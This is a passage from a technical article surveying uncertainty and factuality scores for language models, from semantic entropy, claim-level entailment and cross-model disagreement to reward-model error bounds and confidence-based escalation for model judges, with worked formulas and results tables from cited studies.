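Semantic entropy is zero when all ten answers fall in the same group, whether the answer is right or wrong. This happened on 40% of questions, where the AUROC is 0.500 by construction because every comparison is a tie. There was some signal on the questions with more than one group, where the AUROC was 0.572. Over all 790 questions it was 0.548. With an entailment model on the subset of 200 questions, the AUROC was 0.511 (95% interval 0.419 to 0.594), which is consistent with either guessing or a weak signal.

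TruthfulQA is close to a worst case for scoring agreement in meaning, since a model that has learned a misconception tends to repeat it in every sampled answer. Farquhar and colleagues also tested chat models, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81 across all three model families.

Token entropy, which requires only one answer and the model's token probabilities, did slightly better, scoring 0.603 on the questions with a single group and 0.599 overall. As the table shows, the fully trained model kept 66% of the base model's token entropy, so some uncertainty about word choice can remain after the finished answers have converged. On grade-school mathematics problems, token entropy scored much higher, at 0.724, but answer length alone scored 0.849, and adding token entropy to length improved the prediction by only 0.002.

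## Scoring whether claims are true

Agreement in meaning can't reveal an error that a model repeats in every answer, so factual scores are based on evidence about the claims themselves. This evidence can come from the model that made the claim, from further samples of its answers, or from other models and documents. Evidence from outside the model is most likely to expose a repeated error, but it is the hardest to obtain.

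### The model's own estimate

The cheapest scores need only one answer. Token entropy, which kept a weak signal on TruthfulQA after the sampled answers had converged, is one of them. Another is *perplexity*, which adjusts the probability of an answer for its length. For n tokens with probabilities p, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p )

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so three tokens at 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 have a perplexity of 1.32. A higher value means less trust. But averaging over tokens can hide the one that matters. A sentence with 19 tokens at 0.99 and one doubtful name at 0.3 has a perplexity of 1.07, barely above the 1.01 of a sentence with all 20 tokens at 0.99.

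Two other scores come from prompting the model about its answer. *P(True)*, which Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022, is the probability the model gives the token for "true" when prompted to judge whether its own answer is true. *Stated confidence* is a number or a phrase such as "almost certain" that the model writes when prompted for its confidence. Stated confidence works with any model, including those that don't expose token probabilities, but it is generated text.

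Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared stated confidence with token probability on 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. They asked nine models for the letter of the correct answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and recorded the probability of the letter's token. The table shows six of the nine models. Its last two columns give the share of right answers above and below the token probability that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

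| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Right above threshold | Right below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Gemma 2-27b | 0.56 | 0.76 | 85% | 47% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

All nine models typically stated a confidence between 90 and 100, whether or not the answer was right. With GPT-3.5, 95% of the right answers and 91% of the wrong ones had a stated confidence above the best threshold, so stated confidence was nearly useless for telling them apart. Token probability worked better than stated confidence for every model, and both scores tended to work better in the more accurate models.

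The best threshold for GPT-4o's token probability rounds to 100%, so even a probability of 95% would count as a warning. Bentegeac and colleagues also chose each threshold on the same questions they used to test it, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. On exam questions from mainland China, the AUROC of token probability fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b. Multiple-choice questions also suit this score unusually well, because the whole answer is one letter and the model can't split its probability among different wordings.

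The ranking of the scores is less stable when models write their own answers. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Srey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten scores on TriviaQA, science questions (SciQ) and questions about obscure people and things (PopQA). The table gives the AUROC of three of these scores.

| Model | Question set | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Stated confidence |
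|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3-4B | SciQ | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-3-4B | PopQA | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Ministral-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Ministral-3-8B | SciQ | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Ministral-3-8B | PopQA | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SciQ | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.48 |

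The probability of the answer is the best score in five of the nine rows and the safest default. But for Qwen-3-4B on PopQA, it ranks answers worse than guessing, while the other two scores work well. Someone who picked a score from the medical results alone would have chosen badly for that model and dataset. These are small models, and larger ones may behave more consistently.

### Testing an answer claim by claim

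A hundred-word biography may contain twenty true claims and five false ones. Researchers therefore score and label each claim separately, because a single score for the whole text can't show which claims are false, and neither "right" nor "wrong" describes the whole text accurately.

*FActScore*, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the usual way to label long answers. A language model splits the answer into short claims that each state one fact, so that a sentence calling Michael Collins a retired American astronaut becomes three claims. A language model then checks each claim against the Wikipedia article on the subject, and the score is the share of claims that the article supports:

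FActScore = supported claims / all claims

An answer with one safe claim can score 1, because leaving things out costs nothing. In the version that *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* uses, the grader also rejects any claim that goes beyond the article, even if it is true. The procedure itself seems dependable. Two of the paper's authors read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original answer and three that the program had missed. A second model, GPT-4o, agreed with the grader on 89% to 92% of claims. (Zhang and colleagues, whose method comes next, also checked FActScore against human annotators.)

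FActScore requires a reference article. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Luq*, proposed a score that needs only more samples. The method, LUQ, splits each answer into sentences and uses an entailment model to test whether the other answers to the same question support each sentence. The support that another answer r′ gives to a sentence s is

support(s, r′) = p(entailment) / ( p(entailment) + p(contradiction) )

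In LUQ, the confidence C(x, r) in an answer r is the average support that its sentences get from all the other answers. The uncertainty U(x) of the question is the average of 1 − C(x, r) over all answers. A variant called LUQ-Atomic uses claims instead of sentences. Because entailment models handle short texts better, another variant, LUQ-Pair, compares each sentence with every sentence of the other answer and keeps the best match.

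The formula leaves out the entailment model's third label, neutral, so it can give a high support score to a claim that the other answer doesn't mention. Suppose the entailment model gives such a claim 0.97 for neutral, 0.02 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction. LUQ's support is then 0.02 / 0.03, or 0.67. Using the probability of entailment alone would give 0.02.

Zhang and colleagues tested LUQ on biographies from six models and compared it with FActScore using Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. The correlation ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. A strongly negative value is good because LUQ measures uncertainty and FActScore measures accuracy. For the three models with accessible token probabilities, the correlations were −0.51 to −0.59 for semantic entropy and −0.72 to −0.78 for LUQ. GPT-4 declined to answer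 13% of the questions, and its remaining biographies were mostly accurate and had low uncertainty, so there was little variation from which to calculate a correlation.

Some of the correlation probably reflects fame. Zhang and colleagues found that biographies of people mentioned more often on Wikipedia were more accurate and had lower uncertainty scores. A score could therefore do fairly well across biographies by separating famous people from obscure ones, even if it isn't very good at finding false claims within a biography.

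In an invented example, a model describes Canberra in four claims, and a program tests each claim against five more descriptions from the same model. A claim's entailment score is the share of those five descriptions that support it, and its non-contradiction score is the share that don't contradict it.

| Claim | True? | Support | Contradict | Silent | Entailment | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
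| It is the capital of Australia | Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Walter Burley Griffin won the competition to design it | Yes | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Parliament moved there in 1927 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| It stands on the Murray River | No | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average | 75% true | | | | 0.65 | 0.90 |

Entailment ranks the false claim below two of the true ones but above the date of 1927, which most samples left out. Non-contradiction ignores omissions and gives the false claim the lowest score, but it would also give a perfect score to an invented claim that no other sample mentioned. If all five samples had named the Murray River, neither score would have detected the error.

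For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues turned each claim into questions and compared the replies. Every reply has to address the claim, so this method avoids the problem of samples that don't mention it. But it requires a question with one correct answer, and very short claims often don't allow one. For "Katherine Ryan was an actor", the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" also has "comedian" and "writer" as correct answers, so replies can differ without any being wrong. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" gives the answer away. A sentence that lists all her professions would work better.

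*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, published in February 2026, compares these methods on equal terms. It uses 500 biographies and 400 prompts that ask for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick) each wrote one answer to be scored and ten more for comparison.

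Plain entailment worked best overall for single claims, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 on biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on science and geography. Turning claims into questions reached only 0.62 to 0.65 on biographies and 0.56 to 0.59 on science and geography, and stated confidence mostly fell in between. Entailment also beat LUQ's formula for all five models on both datasets, which is consistent with the problem with neutral pairs. Whole sentences were harder to score than single claims, with a best AUROC of 0.72, because one sentence often mixes true and false claims.

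The order changed when the researchers averaged the claim scores to rate whole answers. The table gives each score's Spearman correlation with graded factuality, averaged over the five models, with the range in brackets. Higher scores mean more confidence. The network score is based on a network that links each claim to every answer that entails it. A claim scores higher when fewer links separate it from the rest of the network.

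| Score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Network of claims and answers | 0.59 (0.45 to 0.69) | 0.21 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Claim entailment | 0.57 (0.44 to 0.66) | 0.21 (0.06 to 0.42) |
| Claims as questions, non-contradiction | 0.49 (0.41 to 0.57) | 0.42 (0.33 to 0.51) |
| Claim non-contradiction | 0.37 (0.24 to 0.45) | 0.39 (0.29 to 0.50) |
| Semantic entropy of the whole answer | 0.34 (0.26 to 0.42) | −0.03 (−0.12 to 0.21) |

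The two best scores on biographies lost most of their value on science and geography, while the two based on non-contradiction did not. The Canberra example suggests why, since a request for "some facts" about a mountain lets the model choose different true facts each time, which lowers entailment but not non-contradiction. But relative to the length of one answer, the samples contained no more distinct claims on science and geography than on biographies. The paper itself suggests that averaging may compound the noise in weaker claim scores. It tests neither explanation, so a user with a new kind of text can't tell in advance which score will work.

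Claim scores also let a program remove doubtful claims and have a model rewrite the answer from the rest. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. The rewritten answer is shorter and sounds more certain than the original, and readers can't tell what the program removed. In the Canberra example, an entailment threshold of 0.5 would drop the true claim about the date and keep the false one about the river, lowering the share of true claims from 75% to 67%.

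The methods differ widely in how much computation they need. For an answer with 25 claims and ten further samples, claim entailment needs 11 extra calls to a language model and 250 entailment tests, which a small model can run. Turning each claim into one question with six replies needs about 175 extra calls. Ten samples may be more than necessary. Going from one sample to three raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five typically added less than 0.01.

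### Disagreement between models

More samples can't expose an error that the model always repeats, but a different model may not share it. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, built a score on this idea. With s for the similarity in meaning of two answers, from 0 to 1, they define

AU(x) = 1 − average s between two answers from the model under test

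TU(x) = 1 − average s between an answer from that model and an answer from a set of other models

EU(x) = TU(x) − AU(x)

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is disagreement within one model, epistemic uncertainty (EU) is the extra disagreement across models, and total uncertainty (TU) is the sum of the two. The term "aleatoric" is imprecise here, because missing knowledge also raises AU.

The question about the capital of Australia shows how the parts interact. In the table, two answers are similar (s = 1) if they name the same city and different (s = 0) if they don't.

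| Model under test | Other models | AU | EU | TU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Sydney | Always Canberra | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 Sydney, 3 Canberra, 1 Melbourne | Always Canberra | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 6 Sydney, 3 Canberra, 1 Melbourne | Always Sydney | 0.54 | −0.14 | 0.40 |
| Always Sydney | Always Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the model is consistently wrong. Its own samples all agree, but the comparison with other models gives the highest possible uncertainty. EU is a difference between two averages, so it can be negative, as in the third row. Since AU cancels out of the sum, total uncertainty is the average disagreement between the model's answers and those of the comparison set. In the experiments, that set includes the model under test, so some comparisons are still within the model. The score is still calculated per question.

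The main experiments used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies, on ten tasks that included question answering, translation, summarisation and mathematics. Hamidieh and colleagues used Llama-3-70B to judge whether answers were correct. To keep the comparison fair, they computed total uncertainty from two answers by each of the five models and AU from ten answers by one model. Total uncertainty had the higher average AUROC on every task. The gains were largest on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts (+0.15), on CoQA (+0.14) and on translation from German (+0.13). On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

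To look at confident errors directly, they pooled the tasks and took the 5% of cases with the lowest AU, where the model's own answers agreed most. In this group, EU was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The difference shrank as AU rose. An earlier method by Xue and colleagues (2025) consults a second model only when the first is moderately inconsistent, so it skips the highly consistent cases, where the comparison helps most.

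The gains look smaller when a system uses the score to withhold answers. When the most uncertain 20% of answers were withheld, accuracy on HotpotQA was 69.2% with total uncertainty and 66.2% with AU. On TriviaQA it was 70.2% and 69.0%, and on TruthfulQA total uncertainty did worse, at 73.0% against 75.0%. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) note in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* that researchers rarely evaluate uncertainty scores as part of a complete system for withholding answers, or test whether such a system can reach a low error rate.

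Cross-model disagreement works best when a question has one correct answer. Two good summaries of an article can differ a lot, and the score counts the difference as uncertainty. The score is also less reliable when models have different strengths, because a model that disagrees with the rest gets the same penalty whether it is right or wrong. EU separated right from wrong answers better on tasks where the models tended to succeed on the same questions (a correlation of 0.72 across very few tasks).

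The method needs no more answers than ordinary sampling, but it requires running or paying for several models. They don't all have to be strong. For example, when Mistral-7B was the model being tested, comparing it with a single model less than half its size still improved the AUROC. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says that using models from different companies worked better than the more complex approaches the team tried.

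Different companies may still train on much of the same text. If all the models learned that the capital is Sydney, total uncertainty is zero, as in the last row of the table. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that shared training data or biases can make the score too low. The gain on TruthfulQA was among the smallest, which they attribute to the variety of valid answers, but misconceptions that the models share would also reduce the gain.

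Documents can show that such a consensus is wrong. A program could run the FActScore check before it shows an answer and use the resulting label as a factual score. This works only where a reliable document covers the claim, because a claim missing from the document may be false or merely unrecorded. A fair test of the score would also need labels from a different source, since labels from the same check would match it automatically.

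### When a score doesn't track truth

Most of these scores measure how a model behaves and rely on that behaviour going along with correctness. Srey and colleagues call it *proxy failure* when the link breaks. Their argument starts from mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing the score reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. If a share p of the answers is right, then

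| AUROC − 0.5 | ≤ √( I / (2p(1 − p)) )

If half the answers are right and the mutual information between the score and correctness is 0.005 nats, the AUROC must be within 0.1 of 0.5, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A score with no information about correctness can do no better than guessing. This information is a property of the score, so a model may know very little about a topic and still have a score that flags its errors well.

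The inequality holds for every score, including those that use documents or other models, so it doesn't show that scores based on a model's behaviour are especially weak. Srey and colleagues prove a more specific result about token entropy, that one can always construct a model whose entropy carries almost no information about correctness. For example, a model might be equally likely to write "Sydney" or "Canberra" and then continue either sentence in the same way. The entropy at each token would be the same for the right answer and the wrong one. The proof doesn't show that real models are like this, so the case for proxy failure in practice rests on experiments such as the ones behind the table of PopQA, SciQ and TriviaQA results.

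Their remedy, *truth anchoring*, trains a small neural network on answers already marked right or wrong. The network takes in the raw score and outputs a probability that the answer is correct. Averaged over the ten scores, truth anchoring cut the expected calibration error for Ministral-3-8B by 17 to 27 percentage points on the three question sets. The average AUROC rose by only 0.03 to 0.05. For several scores it didn't change, as one would expect where the network rescaled a score without reordering the answers.

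The largest gains in AUROC came from reversing scores that had ranked answers backwards. One score, computed from how a model's internal states change from layer to layer, had an AUROC of 0.185 for Gemma-2-9B on PopQA and 0.815 after the correction. The two figures add up to exactly 1, so the network had evidently just reversed the ranking. Because 0.185 is far from 0.5, the inequality implies that the original score already carried a good deal of information. Srey and colleagues count such cases as proxy failure, along with scores whose AUROC is near 0.5, but labelled answers can repair only the reversed ones.

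A few labels may not be enough to find the right direction. With eight labelled answers from PopQA, the average AUROC fell from about 0.77 to 0.26, which suggests that the network learned many of the rankings backwards. With 128 labels, it returned to roughly its original value. Labels from another question set usually improved calibration but barely improved ranking, and training on SciQ lowered the AUROC on PopQA by 0.06.

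A fall in calibration error is weak evidence that a score has come to track truth, unless the score still ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Srey and colleagues report that the correction still helps when some labels are wrong. But with half the labels corrupted, the calibration error on TriviaQA fell by 22.8 points, more than the 17.5 points with clean labels. If corrupting a label means swapping right and wrong, a set of labels with half of them swapped contains no information about truth. A network that learned to output about 0.5 for every answer would show the same improvement, provided the model was right about half the time. On SciQ, the same corruption lowered the AUROC, which measures ranking, by 0.15.

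Giving the network two raw scores from different sources, such as stated confidence and internal states, noticeably improved the ranking, because the second score can add information the first lacks. Both versions need answers that someone can mark right or wrong. Srey and colleagues advise against using the method on open-ended tasks, where it could make a biased or subjective answer look confident.

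## Scoring fit with instructions, preferences and values

Open-ended tasks most need alignment scores. A program can check some instructions directly, such as a request for a one-word answer. But no count or document can show whether a condolence letter is warm enough or whether a chatbot should have refused a request, and people often disagree about both.

### When people disagree

Suppose 100 people compare two condolence letters, and 60 prefer letter A while 40 prefer B. A program that always picks A will agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, and no program can do better. If a researcher uses the majority's choice as the correctness label, the same program is scored as right every time, and the label doesn't record that 40 people preferred B.

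Another option is to predict the split itself. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, measures a model judge's error as the distance between the shares it predicts and the true shares:

error = Σ | predicted share − true share |

The sum runs over the possible verdicts, and the result lies between 0 and 2. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a judge that predicts those percentages has an error of 0. A judge that predicts 100% for A has an error of 0.8, even though most people prefer A.

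Researchers have only a sample of labels, so they have to estimate the true shares. In ChaosNLI, 100 people classified each of 3,113 sentence pairs as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Lail compared the labels from one half of the people with those from the other half and found a distance of 0.158.

Uncertainty about preferences has an aleatoric part, because people disagree with each other, and an epistemic part, because the model's estimate of how they are split may be wrong. Collecting more labels reduces only the epistemic part.

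### From comparisons to rewards

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which someone has marked the better answer. Most reward models connect rewards to choices through the *Bradley-Terry formula*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

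P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.5. If A's reward is 1.2 and B's is 0.4, the difference of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.69. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. With these rewards, the loss is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if the person chose B.

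Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 0.69. The scale has no natural zero, so a reward of 1.2 means little without the reward of another answer to the same prompt to compare it with.

The formula also uses a single reward scale for everyone. If half of all users want short answers and half want long ones, a short answer and a long answer get the same reward and a probability of 0.5. Two answers that nobody can tell apart also get 0.5.

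A probability of 0.69 is a prediction that 69 people in 100 would choose A, but it doesn't show how reliable that prediction is. If each reward may be off by 0.5, A's true reward lies between 0.7 and 1.7 and B's between −0.1 and 0.9. The difference could then be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.8, and the probability anywhere from 0.45 to 0.86. That range includes 0.5, so it is unclear which answer most people would choose. A range of 0.49 to 0.51 also includes 0.5, but it would be a precise prediction that people are evenly split.

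### Error bounds on rewards

An ordinary reward model outputs a reward without error bounds. The most common way to estimate these is to train several versions of the model and measure how much their rewards differ. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. Banerjee and colleagues attribute such differences to randomness in training and to the small amount of preference data, typically hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

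*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of getting bounds.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks each compute a reward from the internal state of one frozen language model |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of small trainable additions change all layers of the language model |
| Dropout | A program switches off random parts of the internal state just before the output and repeats this 20 times |
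| Bayesian last layer | A single linear layer computes the reward, and a formula estimates how uncertain its weights are |

The first three methods take the average of the rewards as the reward r and their standard deviation as the uncertainty u. (With dropout, the reward comes from how much preference training has raised the probability of the answer.) For the Bayesian layer, the uncertainty is

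u = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z )

where z is the list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer inside the language model, and H summarises how the preferred and rejected answers in the training data differed. The value of u is large when z points in a direction that few training comparisons covered. All four methods then set the bounds at r − βu and r + βu. *RewardUQ* uses β = 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, and β = 0.5 for the Bayesian layer. These are chosen settings, so the bounds come with no guarantee of containing the true reward a given share of the time.

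Because rewards have no fixed zero, the heads of an ensemble can differ by constant offsets that inflate the measured uncertainty. Suppose three heads give answer A rewards of 1.2, 11.2 and −8.8, and answer B rewards of 0.4, 10.4 and −9.6. A scores exactly 0.8 higher than B on every head, but the standard deviation of A's reward is 10. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty during training that pulls rewards towards zero. Such offsets may also exaggerate the disagreement over the Superman answer, since the ten scores are raw rewards for a single answer.

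The researchers tuned the methods on about 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from an AI model. They also trained on two other sets, with 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They tested everything on RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. They started with either general Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or versions of Qwen3 that another team had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

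A prediction counts as confident if the bounds of the two rewards don't overlap. In the earlier example they do overlap, between 0.7 and 0.9, so the prediction isn't confident. The main measure credits confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

score = CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

Here w is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, CT the share it ranks confidently and correctly, and CF the share it ranks confidently but wrongly. A model with w = 0.8, CT = 0.4 and CF = 0.05 scores 0.34.

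The choice of starting model and its size mattered most, and no method was best in every setting. Models already trained on preferences gave better results, which is not surprising, since they had learned from at least 95 times as many comparisons as any of the three training sets contained. The difference was especially large for the ensemble of heads and the Bayesian layer, which depend on a frozen language model. With a general starting model, these two did worse than the adapters and dropout. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but trailed the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. Increasing model size improved the score by less and less, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

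Calibration differed little between methods. In the two general models the researchers examined most closely, the expected calibration error was below 0.1 for the predicted preferences and below 0.01 for the bounds. The result for the bounds is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure penalises bounds only when the observed share falls outside them. Bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would have zero error but provide no information about the preferences.

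*RewardUQ* doesn't test whether the bounds improve a model trained on the rewards. Banerjee and colleagues ran a simple simulation of such training with three possible answers, one of which had a very noisy reward estimate. Training on the estimates alone gave a worse result than choosing at random in 39% of runs, compared with 0.15% when training took the noise into account. Their method permits smaller changes where the reward is uncertain, so it is safer partly because the model learns less. When the estimates are accurate, training on them alone may do better.

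### Repeated verdicts

A model judge is a language model that receives a prompt, two answers and instructions for comparing them, then writes a verdict. It needs no training on preferences. Because it samples its tokens at random, it can give a different verdict when run again on the same input.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that pair. Many pairs' verdicts rarely or never changed, but for 28% of pairs, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed. For the least stable pair, 56% differed, which is possible because a judge could also declare a tie. Lowering the temperature to zero reduced the changes but didn't remove them.

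Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of answers that were similar in quality. When the judges marked each answer separately, the two sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A judge without a real preference should split its verdicts, so many of these changes aren't errors, and pairs with an obvious winner would probably show fewer. Still, a single verdict is unreliable when the answers are close. A majority vote needed 11 verdicts on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50, and 15 for the least stable pairs.

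With GPT-4o-mini, answer A won the majority for 72% of the pairs, which the study also reports as a bias towards whichever answer came first. The 72% may instead reflect a preference for one set of answers over the other, because the program shuffled the order on every trial and A elsewhere stands for one fixed answer in each pair.

Asking a judge the same question many times removes only the random part of the error. The two judges reached the same majority verdict on 76% of the pairs, and a reworded prompt with the same meaning changed the majority in 25% of the cases tested. Both judges are small, old models from one company, so the exact rates may not apply to current judges.

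### Estimating a judge's confidence

The share of repeated verdicts that favour the same answer is one confidence score. A cheaper one is the probability that the judge gives to the token for its verdict, and another is the confidence it states in words. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, proposed a fourth, *simulated annotators*, which varies the examples in the prompt. As Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, describe it, each version of the prompt contains several choices made by one human annotator. The confidence is the judge's average probability for the winning answer:

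C(x) = max over answers i of (1/N) Σⱼ P(i is better | x, examples from annotator j)

If five sets of examples lead to probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 for answer A, the confidence in A is their average, 0.74. The 0.4 lowers the average and is a sign that a person with different tastes might choose B.

Jin and colleagues measured how well such scores separate verdicts that match the human choice from those that don't. They also trained a small network to compute the confidence from the judge's probabilities under many combinations of examples. The table gives this separation as AUROC for two judges on four datasets. AlpacaEval covers general instructions, HH-RLHF covers helpfulness and harmlessness, Chatbot Arena covers open conversation, and TL;DR covers summaries.

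| Judge | Confidence score | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Stated in words | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B | Verdict probability | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B | Simulated annotators | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | Trained network | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-70B | Verdict probability | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
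| Llama-3-70B | Simulated annotators | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3-70B | Trained network | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Most of these values are low, partly because people disagree and no confidence score can predict whose choice the dataset recorded. Simulated annotators are barely better than the verdict probability, except on HH-RLHF.

The trained network performed best in every column, but it needs much more data and computation. Jin and colleagues used about 3,000 extra examples per dataset to train it. With five annotators and five examples each, there are up to 155 combinations, and the judge has to run once for each, compared with five runs in total for simulated annotators.

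### Passing doubtful cases on

A judge can keep the cases where its confidence is above a threshold and pass the rest to a stronger judge, and finally to a person. *Trust or Escalate* sets this threshold so that the judge will agree with people at a chosen rate. The user picks a tolerated rate of disagreement α and a small risk δ that the procedure fails. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

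P( judge agrees with the human label | confidence ≥ threshold ) ≥ 1 − α

A program finds the threshold with a calibration set, a sample of cases with human labels. It starts with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it step by step. At each step it counts the disagreements above the threshold and calculates the highest disagreement rate compatible with that count. It stops before this upper bound exceeds α.

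For example, let α be 15% and δ be 10%. If 100 calibration cases lie above a threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 8 of them, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 13% and the threshold passes. If 130 cases lie above the next threshold, with 15 disagreements, the observed rate is 11.5% but the upper bound is about 16%, so the program keeps the earlier threshold.

The method assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from the same source as the new cases, and that disagreement rises almost steadily as confidence falls. Jin and colleagues show that the second assumption can fail. Agreement with people didn't always rise with confidence when GPT-4 judged 500 further AlpacaEval examples, or for simulated annotators with Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena.

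They then tested the full procedure with a target of 85% agreement, 500 calibration cases and 1,000 random splits of the data. Llama-3-8B judged first and passed doubtful cases to Qwen2.5-72B, which passed those it also found doubtful to GPT-OSS-120B. *Coverage* is the share of cases on which any of the three models gave a verdict, and *success* is the share of splits in which agreement reached the target.

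| Dataset | Coverage, simulated annotators | Success | Coverage, trained network | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34% | 91% | 38% | 95% |
| Chatbot Arena | 52% | 90% | 56% | 93% |
| TL;DR | 46% | 74% | 48% | 79% |
| HH-RLHF | 31% | 47% | 37% | 52% |

Since δ was 0.1, at least 90% of the splits should have succeeded. The procedure reached 90% on two datasets by leaving about half to two-thirds of the cases without a verdict. With a cascade that started from Mistral-7B, neither score reached 90% on any dataset. Success was much lower without calibration. When GPT-4 judged alone and kept every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.85, success was 0% on AlpacaEval and HH-RLHF.

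Jin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the uneven relation between confidence and agreement. That explanation is probably incomplete. A test that works through a fixed list of thresholds and stops at the first failure should keep its error rate even if the relation is uneven, and the unevenness should mainly reduce coverage. The cascade may be another cause, because later judges receive only the cases on which earlier judges had low confidence, and these differ from a random calibration sample. Some splits would also miss the target by chance, because the researchers measured agreement on a limited number of test cases.

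SCOPE (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies *conformal prediction* to the same kind of comparison. Conformal methods also set a threshold from labelled calibration cases, and in their standard form they assume that swapping new cases with calibration cases would not change the joint distribution. Calibrating a judge on summaries and then using it on safety questions would violate both this assumption and the first assumption of *Trust or Escalate*.

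### Calibration in a new domain

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested what happens to a judge's confidence when the task changes. They used 13 judges and eight domains of 40 questions each, including mathematics, code, summaries and yes-or-no questions. Each judge gave a probability that an answer was correct. The researchers fitted a correction to these probabilities in one domain and applied it in another, making 1,176 such transfers. Programs supplied almost all of the correctness labels, so the results concern correctness and bear only indirectly on preferences.

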